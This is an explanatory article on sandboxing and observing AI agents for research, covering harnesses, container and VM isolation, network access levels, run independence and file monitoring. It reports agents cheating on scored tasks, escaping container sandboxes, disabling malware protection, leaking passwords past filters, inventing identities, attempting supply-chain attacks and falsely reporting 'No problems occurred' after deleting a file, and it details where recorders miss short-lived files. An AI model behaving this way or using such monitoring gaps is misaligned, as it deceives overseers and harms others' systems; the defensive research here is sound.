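# Isolating and observing autonomous AI agents for research

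## What does it mean to study an AI agent from outside?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can choose and carry out a series of actions, such as reading files, running programs or browsing websites. Researchers study what agents can do and what they tend to do. Because some of these actions would cause damage on an ordinary computer, researchers run the agent on an isolated machine, give it the tools and network access the experiment needs, and record its files, processes and network traffic with software the agent cannot reach.

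Studying an AI agent from outside means relying on what it does to its surroundings. Some researchers instead examine the numbers that make up the model's neural network, and others rely on the agent's own account of its work. Study from outside requires neither, though in practice researchers nearly always read the agent's account too and compare it with what happened.

### From a line of text to a changed file

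The model itself only takes in text and produces text. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), on its own it has no memory between calls and no loop; it answers one prompt and stops. It cannot open a file, though it can write a request to open one.

The harness is the software that acts on such requests. It passes the model its prompts, runs the requested actions, stores the history and ends the run. Many papers call all or part of this software "scaffolding". The model and harness together make up the agent, so a test result applies to the two together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states. The same model can behave quite differently in another harness.

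A tool call is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Hugging Face uses about the smallest example possible, the command `touch foo.txt`, which creates an empty file. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model a prompt with the task, the list of tools and the history so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning, perhaps that it needs an empty file first, and then a tool call asking for the command `touch foo.txt`.
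3. The harness picks the call out of the model's text and passes the command into the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the agent's actions take effect.
4. A shell inside the sandbox runs the command, and the operating system there adds foo.txt to the directory. The disk has now changed.
5. The command's output goes back to the harness. In this case there is none, because `touch` prints nothing when it succeeds.
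6. The harness adds the call and its empty result to the history and sends the longer prompt to the model.

The harness logs all this (prompts, written reasoning, tool calls, results) in a transcript. For this turn, the transcript contains a request and an empty result. The file exists only in the sandbox, so anyone who wants to confirm that it exists has to check there. Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript from the "outcome", the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

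### The smallest complete set-up

A full set-up needs five parts: a model, a harness, a sandbox, a network gateway and a recorder. The model usually runs on its developer's servers. The harness runs on a machine that the researchers control and reaches the model over an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The sandbox is either a container (a group of processes with its own view of files and network, which shares the host's operating-system kernel) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own kernel). The network gateway sits between the sandbox and the internet, and either blocks traffic or lets the agent connect to named addresses and logs each request. The recorder sits outside the sandbox and keeps the traffic log, as well as logs or copies of the agent's files.

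The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built an open-source testing framework called Inspect. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request, while the model runs in a third location. AISI's documentation page, *Sandboxing*, specifies that the main evaluation process handles each tool call, and any shell command the call triggers runs in the sandbox. Because traffic between Inspect and the model never has to pass through the sandbox, researchers can cut the sandbox off from every network and the agent will still work. Inspect's connection to the model has to be monitored separately, and AISI lists a way to manage and audit calls to model providers among the things evaluators need.

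A near-accident in 2023 shows why the harness should run outside the agent's virtual machine. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) asked an agent built on Anthropic's Claude to make sure that its own harness would restart after a crash. To test its script, the agent issued a command to kill the harness, but the command hit a dummy that the researchers had placed in the virtual machine. Had the real harness been running there, the command would have ended the agent's run and stopped the program that kept the transcript.

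Each part handles a different share of what goes on:

| Part | What reaches it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The prompt, and as much of the history as the harness sends | Files it has not opened; the outside logs; the people reading them |
| Harness | Every prompt, reply, tool call and returned result | Changes that a command makes without printing anything |
| Sandbox | Each command, and the files and processes that follow from it | The model's reasoning, unless the agent writes it to a file |
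| Network gateway | Each attempt to connect to an outside address | Anything the agent does without the network |
| Outside recorder | File, process and traffic events | The reasons the model gave for them |

The model may have the least information about a run. In the simplest of the 2023 agents, the harness dropped the earliest actions from the prompt once the history exceeded the model's context limit. From then on, a researcher with the transcript could have information about the start of the run that was no longer available to the model.

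### Three senses of "unobserved"

People call an agent unobserved in three quite different situations, and a run can fit one of them without fitting the others.

Researchers who study an agent from outside ordinarily review a record of its work afterwards rather than watch it live. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how hard a software task an agent can manage. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff launch six runs of every task, about a thousand in all, which in theory finish within a day. Language models, keyword searches and staff then flag runs in which the agent may have gamed the scoring, and several human reviewers go through the flagged ones. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, so a reviewer may open a transcript many days after the agent stopped.

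"Unobserved" can also mean that nobody has told the agent about an observer. One of the 2023 agents, GPT-4-simple, was unobserved in this sense. It received a long description of its circumstances, including the fact that a program on a cloud server was carrying out its commands and monitoring its progress. The description left out the human overseer, who followed the exchange and could step in.

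In the last sense, the agent believes that nobody is observing it. Suppose an agent writes in its reasoning that the server looks abandoned and that no one will read the logs, and then does something it had earlier declined to do. If a recorder is running, the belief is false, but it may still have shaped the action. Conversely, an agent that has been told nothing can notice that its surroundings look staged and suspect a test. Researchers can control who watches and what the prompt discloses, but they cannot set the agent's beliefs directly. They have to infer them from its written reasoning or from differences in its behaviour between conditions. This issue hardly came up with the agents of 2023 because, as Kinniment and colleagues found, they had a poor understanding of their own situation.

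An agent can be unobserved in all three senses and still leave a full record of its actions, because every action has to pass through points that can log it. Prompts reach the model only through the harness, commands enter the sandbox from outside, and connections leave it through the gateway. Logging at these points can happen whether or not anyone is watching, and without the agent knowing. The logs capture only the text that comes out of the model, not the computation inside it.

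Reviewing a record afterward also cannot prevent an action. The overseers in 2023 could stop an email before it was sent, but someone who reads the transcript a week later cannot. When nobody watches live, the boundary around the agent has to block any action the researchers want to prevent.

A person or a program must also read what the recorder kept. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) timed eight people as they looked up facts about agent runs, such as which files a run had produced. Participants averaged 145 seconds per question and got 80% right with an existing viewer, compared with 90 seconds and 93% with one the researchers had designed for the purpose. The sample is small, but at the faster rate, looking up one fact in each of a thousand transcripts would take about 25 hours.

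### Why not just ask the model questions?

Question-and-answer tests are far cheaper. A researcher sends a prompt and grades the response. For a system that only produces text, this covers much of its behavior. Kinniment and colleagues objected that the risk from an AI system depends on how it behaves in real environments, whereas the usual benchmarks consist of short, self-contained problems such as multiple-choice questions.

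Length is one part of the difference, because each step in a long run builds on earlier ones, including their mistakes. One agent in the 2023 tests had to research a particular person. It passed the job to a copy of itself but left out the person's university, and the copy returned material on somebody else with the same name. The agent based everything it wrote afterwards on that material. A grader who saw any one of its answers alone would have found nothing especially odd.

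Persistent files matter for a related reason. GPT-4-simple was told in its prompt that it could leave instructions on the server for later instances of itself and read the plans of earlier ones. Such an agent carries over information that isn't in its current prompt, so a test that starts fresh with every question would miss it. An agent can also cause side effects, which are changes beyond the result the researcher asked for, such as the kill command. It may complete its task perfectly but also delete a directory, and its final answer may not mention the deletion.

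The strongest reason to observe an agent is probably that it may do things nobody asked for, and a questionnaire can only cover what its writer has thought of. In a benign case described by Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking under an airline's written policy. It found a loophole in the policy and served the customer better than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test marked it as a failure. In a less benign case, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and the model cheated on some of the tasks. METR measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in working hours of a human expert, at which the agent succeeds half the time. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWeek, 2026) reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours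 if they counted as successes. Someone had to examine how the agent completed the tasks to tell legitimate successes from cheating, because the score alone would not have shown the difference.

Unrequested behaviour may also be rare, and agents vary from run to run. If an agent does something with probability *p* in any one run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A behaviour that occurs in one run out of a hundred has only about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred runs. Researchers therefore want set-ups that they can start many times from the same state and leave unattended.

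### From 2023 to 2026

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR, ran the tests that Kinniment and colleagues described. The team wanted to know whether agents could acquire money and computing power, copy themselves to new machines and adapt when a plan failed. It built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and ran each once on the same 12 tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a file system to phishing the login details of a real student, who had consented. Human overseers checked actions that would affect the outside world, redirected any phishing email to themselves and played the student's part. When a model refused by writing that it could not do a task, an overseer replaced that sentence with one announcing a plan, because the team was testing ability rather than willingness. The agents managed only the easiest tasks. They got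 stuck in loops, invented results and misread error messages. The phishing run, the longest attempt that the paper recounts, failed after more than a hundred actions. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from able to spread on their own, but warned that the tests gave little assurance about the next generation.

Later measurements have supported that caution. In early 2026, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest measured time horizon had gone from about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR has since added longer ones. By November, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as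 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures measure the difficulty of the work, and an agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than a human. But agents' actual running times have grown too. Zhao and colleagues describe agents that often run for hours or days, each in a sandbox that persists between turns. The 2023 team could at least try to approve every action, but no overseer can do that for runs this long.

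Evaluators now get more from developers than they used to. The 2023 team had the public models and one pre-release version of GPT-4, and did no fine-tuning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version of it, access to the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR had this access under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

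## How can an agent be isolated and still use a network?

An agent can work in a sandbox with no network, because the harness passes its commands in from outside. But much of the behaviour researchers want to observe, such as how an agent writes to strangers or treats a neighbouring server, requires something for the agent to connect to. Researchers have to decide how much of a network to provide and how to separate it from other people's systems.

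### Three axes of isolation

The protocol that AISI published with its Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit in August 2025 classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can call and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the agent from escaping the sandbox or compromising the machine that runs it. Network isolation controls what the agent can do to other systems over a network, including the internet.

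A strong setting on one axis doesn't make up for a weak one on another. An agent inside a well-built virtual machine can still send a threatening email if the network allows it, and an agent with no network access can still damage the host if its container is badly configured. The axes also overlap. Some model providers offer web search and code execution as tools that run on the provider's own servers, and METR's *Isolation Levels* points out that the sandbox's network rules don't govern those tools. If a researcher disconnects the sandbox but leaves the provider's search tool on, the agent can still reach the web. METR advises treating the use of such a tool as granting network access. Its testing platform, Hawk, can reject requests for these tools in high-security runs. The error message omits the name of the setting that would allow them, because the model being tested might read it.

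The toolkit consists of three plugins for Inspect. The first uses Docker Compose to start a group of containers and is the easiest to begin with. The second uses Kubernetes, software that starts and stops containers across many machines as demand changes. The third uses Proxmox to run full virtual machines for high-risk tests. In 2025 AISI worried mainly that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, though it was also running more tests in which agents deliberately tried to escape. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and Apollo Research have adopted parts of the toolkit, and METR built Hawk on top of Inspect.

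### Containers, kernels and virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program must send it a request, known as a system call, to open a file, use more memory or make a connection. Host isolation depends mostly on which kernel handles these calls.

In a container, the host's own kernel does. As VMware explains in its documentation, Linux has no single object that corresponds to a container. The software that starts one combines several kernel settings:

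1. Namespaces give a group of processes its own list of processes, its own file tree and its own network interfaces. When the agent runs a command to read `/etc/passwd`, the kernel looks for that path in the container's file tree and returns the container's copy. The host has a file with the same name, but the agent has no path that leads to it.
2. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much processor time and memory the group can use, so a runaway program can't starve the rest of the machine.
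3. Security modules such as SELinux refuse particular actions even to a process that would otherwise have the right to perform them.

A single kernel enforces all of this isolation, and every container on the machine shares that kernel with the host. If the agent finds a flaw in the kernel, or if someone has given the container more privileges than it needs, the isolation may fail. Code that takes over the kernel controls everything running on it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 containers with known weaknesses, and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could break out of every one in at least one attempt.

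A virtual machine runs a separate operating system, with its own kernel, on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. Many agent platforms use a slimmed-down version, the microVM. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product in which every agent gets a microVM with its own Linux kernel and cannot see the host's processes. An agent that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor.

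METR also uses gVisor, which is somewhere between the two. It is an ordinary program on the host that emulates a kernel and handles the agent's system calls itself, so an attack written for the real kernel hits the emulated one. Some controls that a normal container locks down look open inside gVisor because they are emulated. METR therefore advises anyone scoring an escape test to check whether the agent reached the host, and to ignore how dangerous the visible controls look.

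Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a hypervisor as the minimum and to run containers inside its virtual machines. The container removes privileges and network access the agent doesn't need, which makes the virtual machine's kernel harder to attack. If the container fails, the virtual machine limits the damage. The researchers used the same nesting in their own tests, hiding a file in the virtual machine but outside the container. An agent that retrieved the file had proved it could escape the container, but it was still cut off from the machine running the experiment.

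None of the options for stronger host isolation on METR's platform gives the agent a graphics processor, which many machine-learning tasks require. A researcher can make an exception for part of the sandbox, but that part then runs as an ordinary container on the host's kernel. METR suggests compensating for the weaker isolation with other restrictions, such as removing internet access or having a person approve the agent's actions.

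### Five levels of network access

| Level | What researchers can see | What harm remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Work on files and programs; connections that the agent attempts | Damage inside the sandbox; escape through the host |
| Allowlist proxy | Use of a few real sites, request by request | Leaks to an allowed site; unwanted effects on it |
| Controlled services | Complete emails, messages and transactions, with receipts | Little, if the agent has no other route out |
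| Simulated internet | Choices among many sites and correspondents | Little outside, but the results may mislead |
| Open internet | Real actions and real responses | Harm to people and systems anywhere |

An agent can be run without outside network access. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes this setup on Hawk, where a sandbox can by default reach only its sibling containers and the cluster's name server, which translates names into numerical addresses. A stricter setting blocks those too. The harness can still reach the sandbox because it uses the container platform's control channel rather than the sandbox's network. This isolation is enough for many programming tasks, but it is poor for studying how an agent behaves towards others, since the researcher sees the agent try an address and fail but not what it would have done next. The agent can also still learn about its surroundings,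 as AISI found when an agent with outside access only to language models identified the organisation from certificates and network settings.

An **allowlist proxy** lets an agent connect only to approved domains. EnvTraverse, a framework that connects the same agent to games, mazes and command-line tasks, uses one. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) runs the agent and the task environment in separate Docker containers, which exchange actions and results over HTTP. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs inside the agent's container and has to contact its model, so that container needs a network connection, whereas an Inspect sandbox can go without one. The proxy allows connections only to the domains that the model service needs. The environment's container has no such restriction. It may use the internet, and it may offer internet access to the agent as one of the actions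 in the task, so anyone who wants to know what the agent can reach has to examine both containers.

METR's proxy is more restrictive, and for an ordinary allowed site it accepts only the kinds of web request that normally fetch something, with virtually no content attached. The agent can download packages and copy code repositories from GitHub, but it can't upload packages or send changes back to the repositories. Programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate, so the proxy can read encrypted requests and log each one's method, path and outcome.

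Even so, an agent can send data out. If it requests a page whose address contains a password, the site's owner receives the password, whether or not the page exists. A plain request for a page can also change something on some sites. On certain other network settings, METR's filter checks only the host's name, so an agent can upload a file to an allowed package index. An allowlist reduces the number of outsiders an agent can affect, but the agent can still affect those on the list.

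Researchers can run the services an agent contacts themselves, instead of filtering its traffic to real sites. For *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) built 328 office tasks, each containing a trap, such as a malicious instruction in a web page or an uploaded file. The researchers ran the web, mail, messaging and other services that handled and recorded the agents' requests. An email to an outsider went to the researchers' mail server, where a checking program could determine exactly what the agent had sent.

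The team ran 20 combinations of harness and model on all the tasks, for a total of 6,560 runs. In 68% of runs, the agent did something the researchers had defined in advance as unsafe. In 4,344 runs, about two thirds, it did so and also completed the work it was asked to do, so someone who read only the finished document would have had no reason for concern. The tasks contained traps, so the rate is little guide to how often agents act unsafely in everyday office work.

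These services recorded the agents' behaviour but did not confine it. The containers could still reach the public internet, and Zhou and colleagues relied on fake credentials and targets to limit harm. If an agent had ignored the controlled mail server and contacted a real website, the researchers' services would not have recorded the contact. To get the low risk given in the table, researchers have to combine such services with a network that connects to nothing else.

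In RAS-Eval, a security-testing framework, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also run the attacker's server locally. It receives the invented secrets that an agent leaks and supplies harmless files in place of malware. This lets researchers distinguish an agent that agrees to leak data from one that succeeds, since an attempt can fail for mundane reasons such as a missing program.

How closely a simulated service matches the real one depends on the work put into it. *ClawsBench* (2026) built copies of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack and compared their responses with ones captured from real accounts. The comparison revealed 11 recurring kinds of bug in the copies and 65 peculiarities of the real services. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) argues that such copies are sufficient because the skill an agent needs depends on the format of requests and responses, not on the software behind them. It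 acknowledges that real interfaces change over time and that real login procedures are more complicated.

That argument is convincing for measuring skill but weaker for studying conduct. An agent may use somebody else's password or invent an identity to get past a login page, and a copy of the site that skips the login removes the opportunity to do either.

**A simulated internet** with enough imitation sites lets an agent browse, compare and change its mind. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds websites as small local programs with their own databases, filled mostly from public data. It routes the real domain names to the local machine, so the agent enters the usual address and gets the replica. *WebHarbor* (2026) takes a similar approach to sites with accounts, bookings and payments, which change only local records.

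Separate replicas don't reproduce the connections between sites on the real web, where an email may lead to a shop and the shop to a forum. *MUZZLE* (2026) contrasts WebArena, a widely used collection of test sites that don't interact, with The Zoo, in which mail, social networks and shops run in containers on one network and can share data. Researchers can reset all of The Zoo to the same state before each run.

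An agent in any of these replicas finds nothing if it looks for a site nobody has built. Chopra, in *Asking agents to make money to survive*, avoided this by having a language model simulate the world in response to the agent's actions. The agent had tools for a command line, web search, fetching pages, email and a Bitcoin wallet, but every call went to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which wrote a plausible response. The simulator had to be consistent, so that a file the agent wrote would contain the same text when the agent opened it again. A smaller model had proved too inconsistent for this. The simulator had no internet access either, so nothing the agent did could reach the real internet. Chopra had considered giving the agent read-only access to the real internet but decided against it because a request can carry information out, which is also a limitation of METR's proxy.

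The agents were told to earn money "by any means necessary" or die when they ran out of tokens (chunks of text, often parts of words). One agent started with 10,000 tokens and the other with a million. The first kept reminding itself to stay lawful and earned nothing. The second made up a name, a birth date, an address and an education when an imaginary job site asked for its real name. A mock service without a registration form would not have brought out this behaviour.

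These were two exploratory runs, so the difference between them may be due to chance rather than the budget. A bigger problem is that both agents decided within a few turns that their world was simulated. When Chopra stated in the prompt that this was not a simulation, the agent in that run still suspected one. The simulator also invents its responses, so its rejection of the second agent's made-up answer to a test for human users is not evidence of what a real website would have done.

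A simulation is most useful for studying behaviour that would be unacceptable outside it. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than the company's earlier models did. AISI could count these episodes without putting any real project at risk.

Giving an agent access to the **open internet** lets researchers see how real sites and people respond instead of guessing, but they lose control over whom the agent affects. In July 2026, an agent in one of AISI's security tests proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. Researchers disagree about when, if ever, open internet access is justified.

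Wider network access can also weaken the record of what an agent does. On METR's platform, an agent with access to a short list of sites normally goes through the logging proxy. If the researcher allows the whole internet instead, some configurations remove the proxy, along with its request log and its limits on the kinds of requests the agent may send. METR recommends that people approve tool calls as they happen in high-risk runs, since isolation limits where an agent can go but not what it does there.

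### A simulated company

Some behaviour only appears when an agent can move between several machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved beyond adapting public capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent retrieves hidden data from a target, because they are too simple and rarely include defenders who monitor the network. AISI's replacements, called cyber ranges, contain a variety of operating systems, a realistic network layout and defensive software.

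The security company Irregular used a similar environment to study agents assigned ordinary office work. For *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (2026), Irregular invented a company called MegaCorp and built it a real network with working servers and applications, including a virtual machine running Windows Server. It simulated parts of the outside world, including a page of source code that one agent consulted and a download link that another received. An agent that looked for help beyond the company could therefore find some, which a sealed network would not have allowed.

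The agents had three jobs. In one, a lead agent and an analyst looked up information in the company's internal wiki. In another, a single agent downloaded files to a backup server when employees asked for them. In the third, an author and a reviewer turned technical documents into social media posts, while a filter checked the posts for passwords and other secrets.

In some runs, the agents got past the wiki's access controls, switched off the backup server's malware protection, or got a password past the filter, although none of their instructions mentioned hacking. Irregular gives the overall frequency only as "a meaningful fraction of runs", and in the social media task the agents usually refused.

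Irregular says in its summary that it used no adversarial prompting. That description fits the wiki task best. In the backup task the requested file was malware, and in the social media task a malicious user demanded that the post include login details. The system prompts also told the lead agent not to take no for an answer and the backup agent not to accept errors for any reason. Irregular considers such phrasing common in commercial agents, which may be true. The experiment shows that an agent under pressure to finish a routine job sometimes treats a security control as one more obstacle, but it can't show how agents behave without such phrasing.

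According to Irregular, no agent breached the divisions between parts of the network, because the agents used only connections they were allowed to make. Researchers can expect the same in a similar study. Network rules can keep an agent inside the fake company, but they won't stop it from misusing servers it has permission to use.

### Keeping parallel runs apart

The formula for the chance of seeing a rare behaviour at least once assumes that the runs are independent. Researchers often do hundreds of runs at the same time on the same machines, and the runs aren't independent if one agent can affect another. If one agent alters a software package in a shared store and 99 other agents then install it, all hundred runs may show strange behaviour, and a researcher could mistake a single event for a common tendency.

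The basic remedy is for runs to share nothing that an agent can change. In Zhou and colleagues' study, every run had a new container with its own workspace, session and records directory, and tasks that involved a code repository used a separate project each time. On METR's platform, network rules block connections to containers in other runs. The platform applies these rules to the sending container, so a container that lacked them could still contact the others. METR therefore warns against treating the shared area of the cluster as a boundary in itself.

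Agents can also affect each other through shared accounts. Two agents with one mailbox can read each other's messages, and if they share an account on a paid service, one can use up the quota and make the other fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. It also helps if agents never hold the credentials. METR's proxy can add a secret key to a request after it leaves the sandbox, so an agent can use a service without having the key, and the University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* describes a set-up that keeps the Claude sign-in token on the host. This protects the key, but two runs that use the same key still share an account.

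Shared caches are easy to overlook because engineers add them for speed and don't think of them as connections. A cache keeps a copy of a downloaded package so that the next run doesn't have to fetch it. If agents can write to the cache, one agent can leave a file for another. Even if they can't, a cache that stores packages as agents request them will have contents that depend on earlier agents' requests. A public package repository creates the same problem on a larger scale. An agent with permission to upload can leave something there for any agent with permission to download, even though no rule allows the two to connect. Researchers can avoid this by filling a private copy of the repository before the first run and making it read-only, or by giving each run its own cache and deleting it afterwards.

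A shared public address links unrelated runs, and this link is hard to remove. All outbound traffic from METR's platform comes from a single address. If one agent misbehaves and a website blocks that address, agents in other runs also lose access to the site, and their transcripts will contain only an unexplained error.

### A worked example with three agents

Suppose researchers want to watch three agents share a small programming job. Agent 1 reads documentation on one public website, agent 2 writes the code and agent 3 reviews it. Each runs in its own container inside its own microVM. They communicate through a mail server that stores every message, and agent 2 can install software from a read-only package mirror. Agent 1 reaches the documentation site through a gateway outside the sandbox. Each container has a fixed list of the internal services' addresses, so the agents need no name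 server. The recorder collects its logs from the host and needs no connection to the agents.

The complete list of permitted connections is short:

| From | To | Port | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Mail server | TCP 8025 | Send and collect messages |
| Agent 2 | Mail server | TCP 8025 | Send and collect messages |
| Agent 3 | Mail server | TCP 8025 | Send and collect messages |
| Agent 2 | Package mirror | TCP 8080 | Download software |
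| Agent 1 | Gateway | TCP 3128 | Request documentation pages |
| Gateway | Documentation site | TCP 443 | Fetch those pages |
| Gateway | Name server | UDP and TCP 53 | Look up the site's address |
| Harness | Each agent's container | Platform's control channel | Run commands, copy files |
| Harness | Model service | TCP 443 | Send prompts, receive replies |

The three agents, the mail server, the mirror and the gateway could each try to contact the other five components, which gives 30 possible connections, counting each direction separately. The table permits five of them, each on one port. The other 25 must fail on every port, as must any attempt to use an unlisted port on a permitted connection.

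Researchers can check this before the run, from inside each container:

1. Read the final network configuration, after all the software has filled in its defaults, and look for any entry that stands for the whole internet. On METR's standard setting, internet access for one container extends to every container in the sandbox except those with no network whatsoever. This is why the gateway in the example sits outside.
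2. Make each permitted connection and wait for a proper reply. If the mail server is down, every test of who can't reach it will pass for the wrong reason.
3. Start a temporary program on each component that answers any connection, then try the 25 forbidden pairs and the unlisted ports. Without something there to answer, a failed connection doesn't prove that a rule blocked it. The opposite error is possible too, since some of METR's networks accept every connection at first and reset it a moment later, so a simple scan finds every port open. Only a reply from the other side counts as a connection.
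4. Try to reach the outside from everything except the gateway. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a guide from a software vendor, recommends using both a name and a fixed numerical address, because a filter may stop a web request and still let the name lookup through, and the lookup alone can reveal information. The private addresses of the research organisation, the containers of other runs and the cloud provider's metadata address, from which a machine can often obtain credentials, need separate attempts.
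5. Repeat one request from two places. Kubernetes' *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* demonstrates a rule by copying a GitHub repository successfully in one sandbox and failing to do so in another, then adding permission for the second and watching the same command succeed. Here, agent 1's container should be able to fetch a documentation page and agent 2's should not. Granting agent 2 access for a minute, and then withdrawing it, confirms that the rule was responsible.
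6. Compare the gateway's log with the list of attempts. A request that went through without an entry means that there is a second route or that the log is incomplete.

The researchers then delete the temporary programs, restore the containers to a clean state and begin the experiment. They have to do the checking themselves in Hawk, for example, because it does not yet run an automatic probe before a sensitive test. Results from a laptop don't carry over to other systems, because Docker, Kubernetes and cloud services enforce the same settings differently. No list of tests is complete. While developing their benchmark, Marchand and colleagues discovered four unintended ways out of their containers, and they kept looking for more by reading the transcripts of successful escapes.

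Testing connections one at a time also misses the routes that agents can form together. Agent 3 has no access to the web, but it can ask agent 1 by mail to fetch a page, and agent 1 can mail back the text. Agent 3 can also send agent 1 data to include in a request to the documentation site. Every connection these routes use is on the permitted list. To cut agent 3 off from the web entirely, the researchers have to remove agent 1's access, remove the mail server, or have a person or program inspect each message between the two agents before delivery.

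## How are an agent's files and actions recorded from outside?

Network rules limit where an agent can connect, but researchers also need to know what it did with the files and connections it had, which the agent's own account may leave out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers reports of agents misusing file systems, including one in which the agent said "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

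Suppose an agent makes a single tool call, to run a script named `build.py`. The script writes a temporary file into a directory that the sandbox shares with the host, sends the contents to a permitted website, deletes the file 12 seconds after creating it and prints "Build complete". The transcript contains the command and those two words. Researchers have six common ways to recover the rest:

| Method | What researchers could recover | What they would lack |
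|---|---|---|
| Directory watcher | The file's name and the order of events; its contents, if the watcher copied it in time | With the older Linux interface, the process responsible |
| Snapshot every 60 seconds | The full contents, with a 20% chance | Any sign of the file, if no snapshot fell within the 12 seconds |
| Container's writable layer | Nothing | The file, which was in a shared directory and is gone |
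| Disk image after the run | Perhaps remnants of the deleted data | When and why the file existed |
| Network flow log | The website's address, the time and the amount of data | The data itself, and the file it came from |
| Kernel trace | The script's process, its file operations and its connection | The contents and the purpose |

### Watching a directory

On Linux, a program can have the kernel notify it whenever something in a directory changes. The older interface for this is inotify. According to the Linux manual's *inotify(7)* page, it reports when files are created, opened, modified, renamed or deleted, and the events arrive in order. The events don't identify the process or user responsible, so if two agents share the directory, a researcher can't tell from the log which one acted.

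Each watch covers one directory but not its subdirectories, so an agent may create a subdirectory and fill it before the watcher adds a watch there. The kernel merges identical events that the watcher hasn't read yet, so the log can't be used to count events accurately. When too many events pile up, the kernel drops the excess and records an overflow notice. Researchers can then see that the record has a gap, but not what happened during it. A program can also edit a file without producing an event by mapping the file into memory and changing it there.

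An event also includes the file's name but not its contents. The watcher has to open the file and copy it, and the agent may already have deleted it. If the file exists for twelve seconds, the watcher has plenty of time to copy it, but a few milliseconds may not be enough.

A newer interface, fanotify, fixes several of these problems. According to the Linux manual's *fanotify(7)* page, fanotify supplies the process ID and can cover a whole file system, including subdirectories created later. It can also delay the opening of a file until the recorder responds, so the recorder has time to copy it. It still misses memory-mapped edits, and its queue can overflow too.

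A host can make the same directory available at several places, called mounts, and a listener that marks only one mount misses changes made through another. Researchers who share a directory with a container should therefore mark the entire file system. They should also run the listener on the machine that holds the files, because neither interface reports changes that another computer makes over a network file system.

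### Snapshots and the chance of missing a file

A snapshot records the state of a directory at one moment. The recorder usually computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes when the contents do. Comparing the hashes from two snapshots shows which files appeared, disappeared or changed. If the recorder also kept copies of the files, a line-by-line comparison, or diff, shows what changed inside them.

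Fingerprinting every file by hashing it takes time, so recorders set limits. The research assistant in *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) scans up to 20,000 files per comparison and fingerprints files of up to 512 MB. Beyond those limits, it marks the comparison as incomplete or the file as not fingerprinted, so a reader doesn't mistake a skipped file for an unchanged one. It also doesn't assume a file is unchanged because its size and time stamp are the same. A program can replace a file's contents with others of equal length and then reset the time stamp.

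Periodic snapshots have a more basic weakness, which is that anything can happen between them. Suppose the recorder takes one every *T* seconds, starting at a random moment, and a file exists for *d* seconds. If *d* is at least *T*, one of the snapshots must fall within the file's lifetime. If *d* is shorter, at most one can, and the chance that it does is the fraction of the interval that the file covers. The probability of catching the file is therefore

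P = min(1, *d*/*T*).

The file in the example has a 12/60, or 20%, chance of appearing in a snapshot. If an agent creates ten such files at independent times, the researchers have a 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, chance of seeing at least one. On average they will catch two, and the chance of catching all ten is about one in ten million. Snapshots like these can reveal that an agent makes temporary files, but they are a poor way to count or collect them.

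The 89% figure assumes that the files appear at independent times. If a script writes all ten files in one burst and deletes them together 12 seconds later, a snapshot captures either all of them or none, and the chance of recording any of them is only 20%. The formula also treats a snapshot as instantaneous. A real scan reads the directory file by file, so it can miss a file that is created and deleted in a part it has already passed. The same calculation applies to changes that an agent reverses. If the agent edits a test and restores the original text 12 seconds later, only a snapshot taken during those 12 seconds will contain the edited version.

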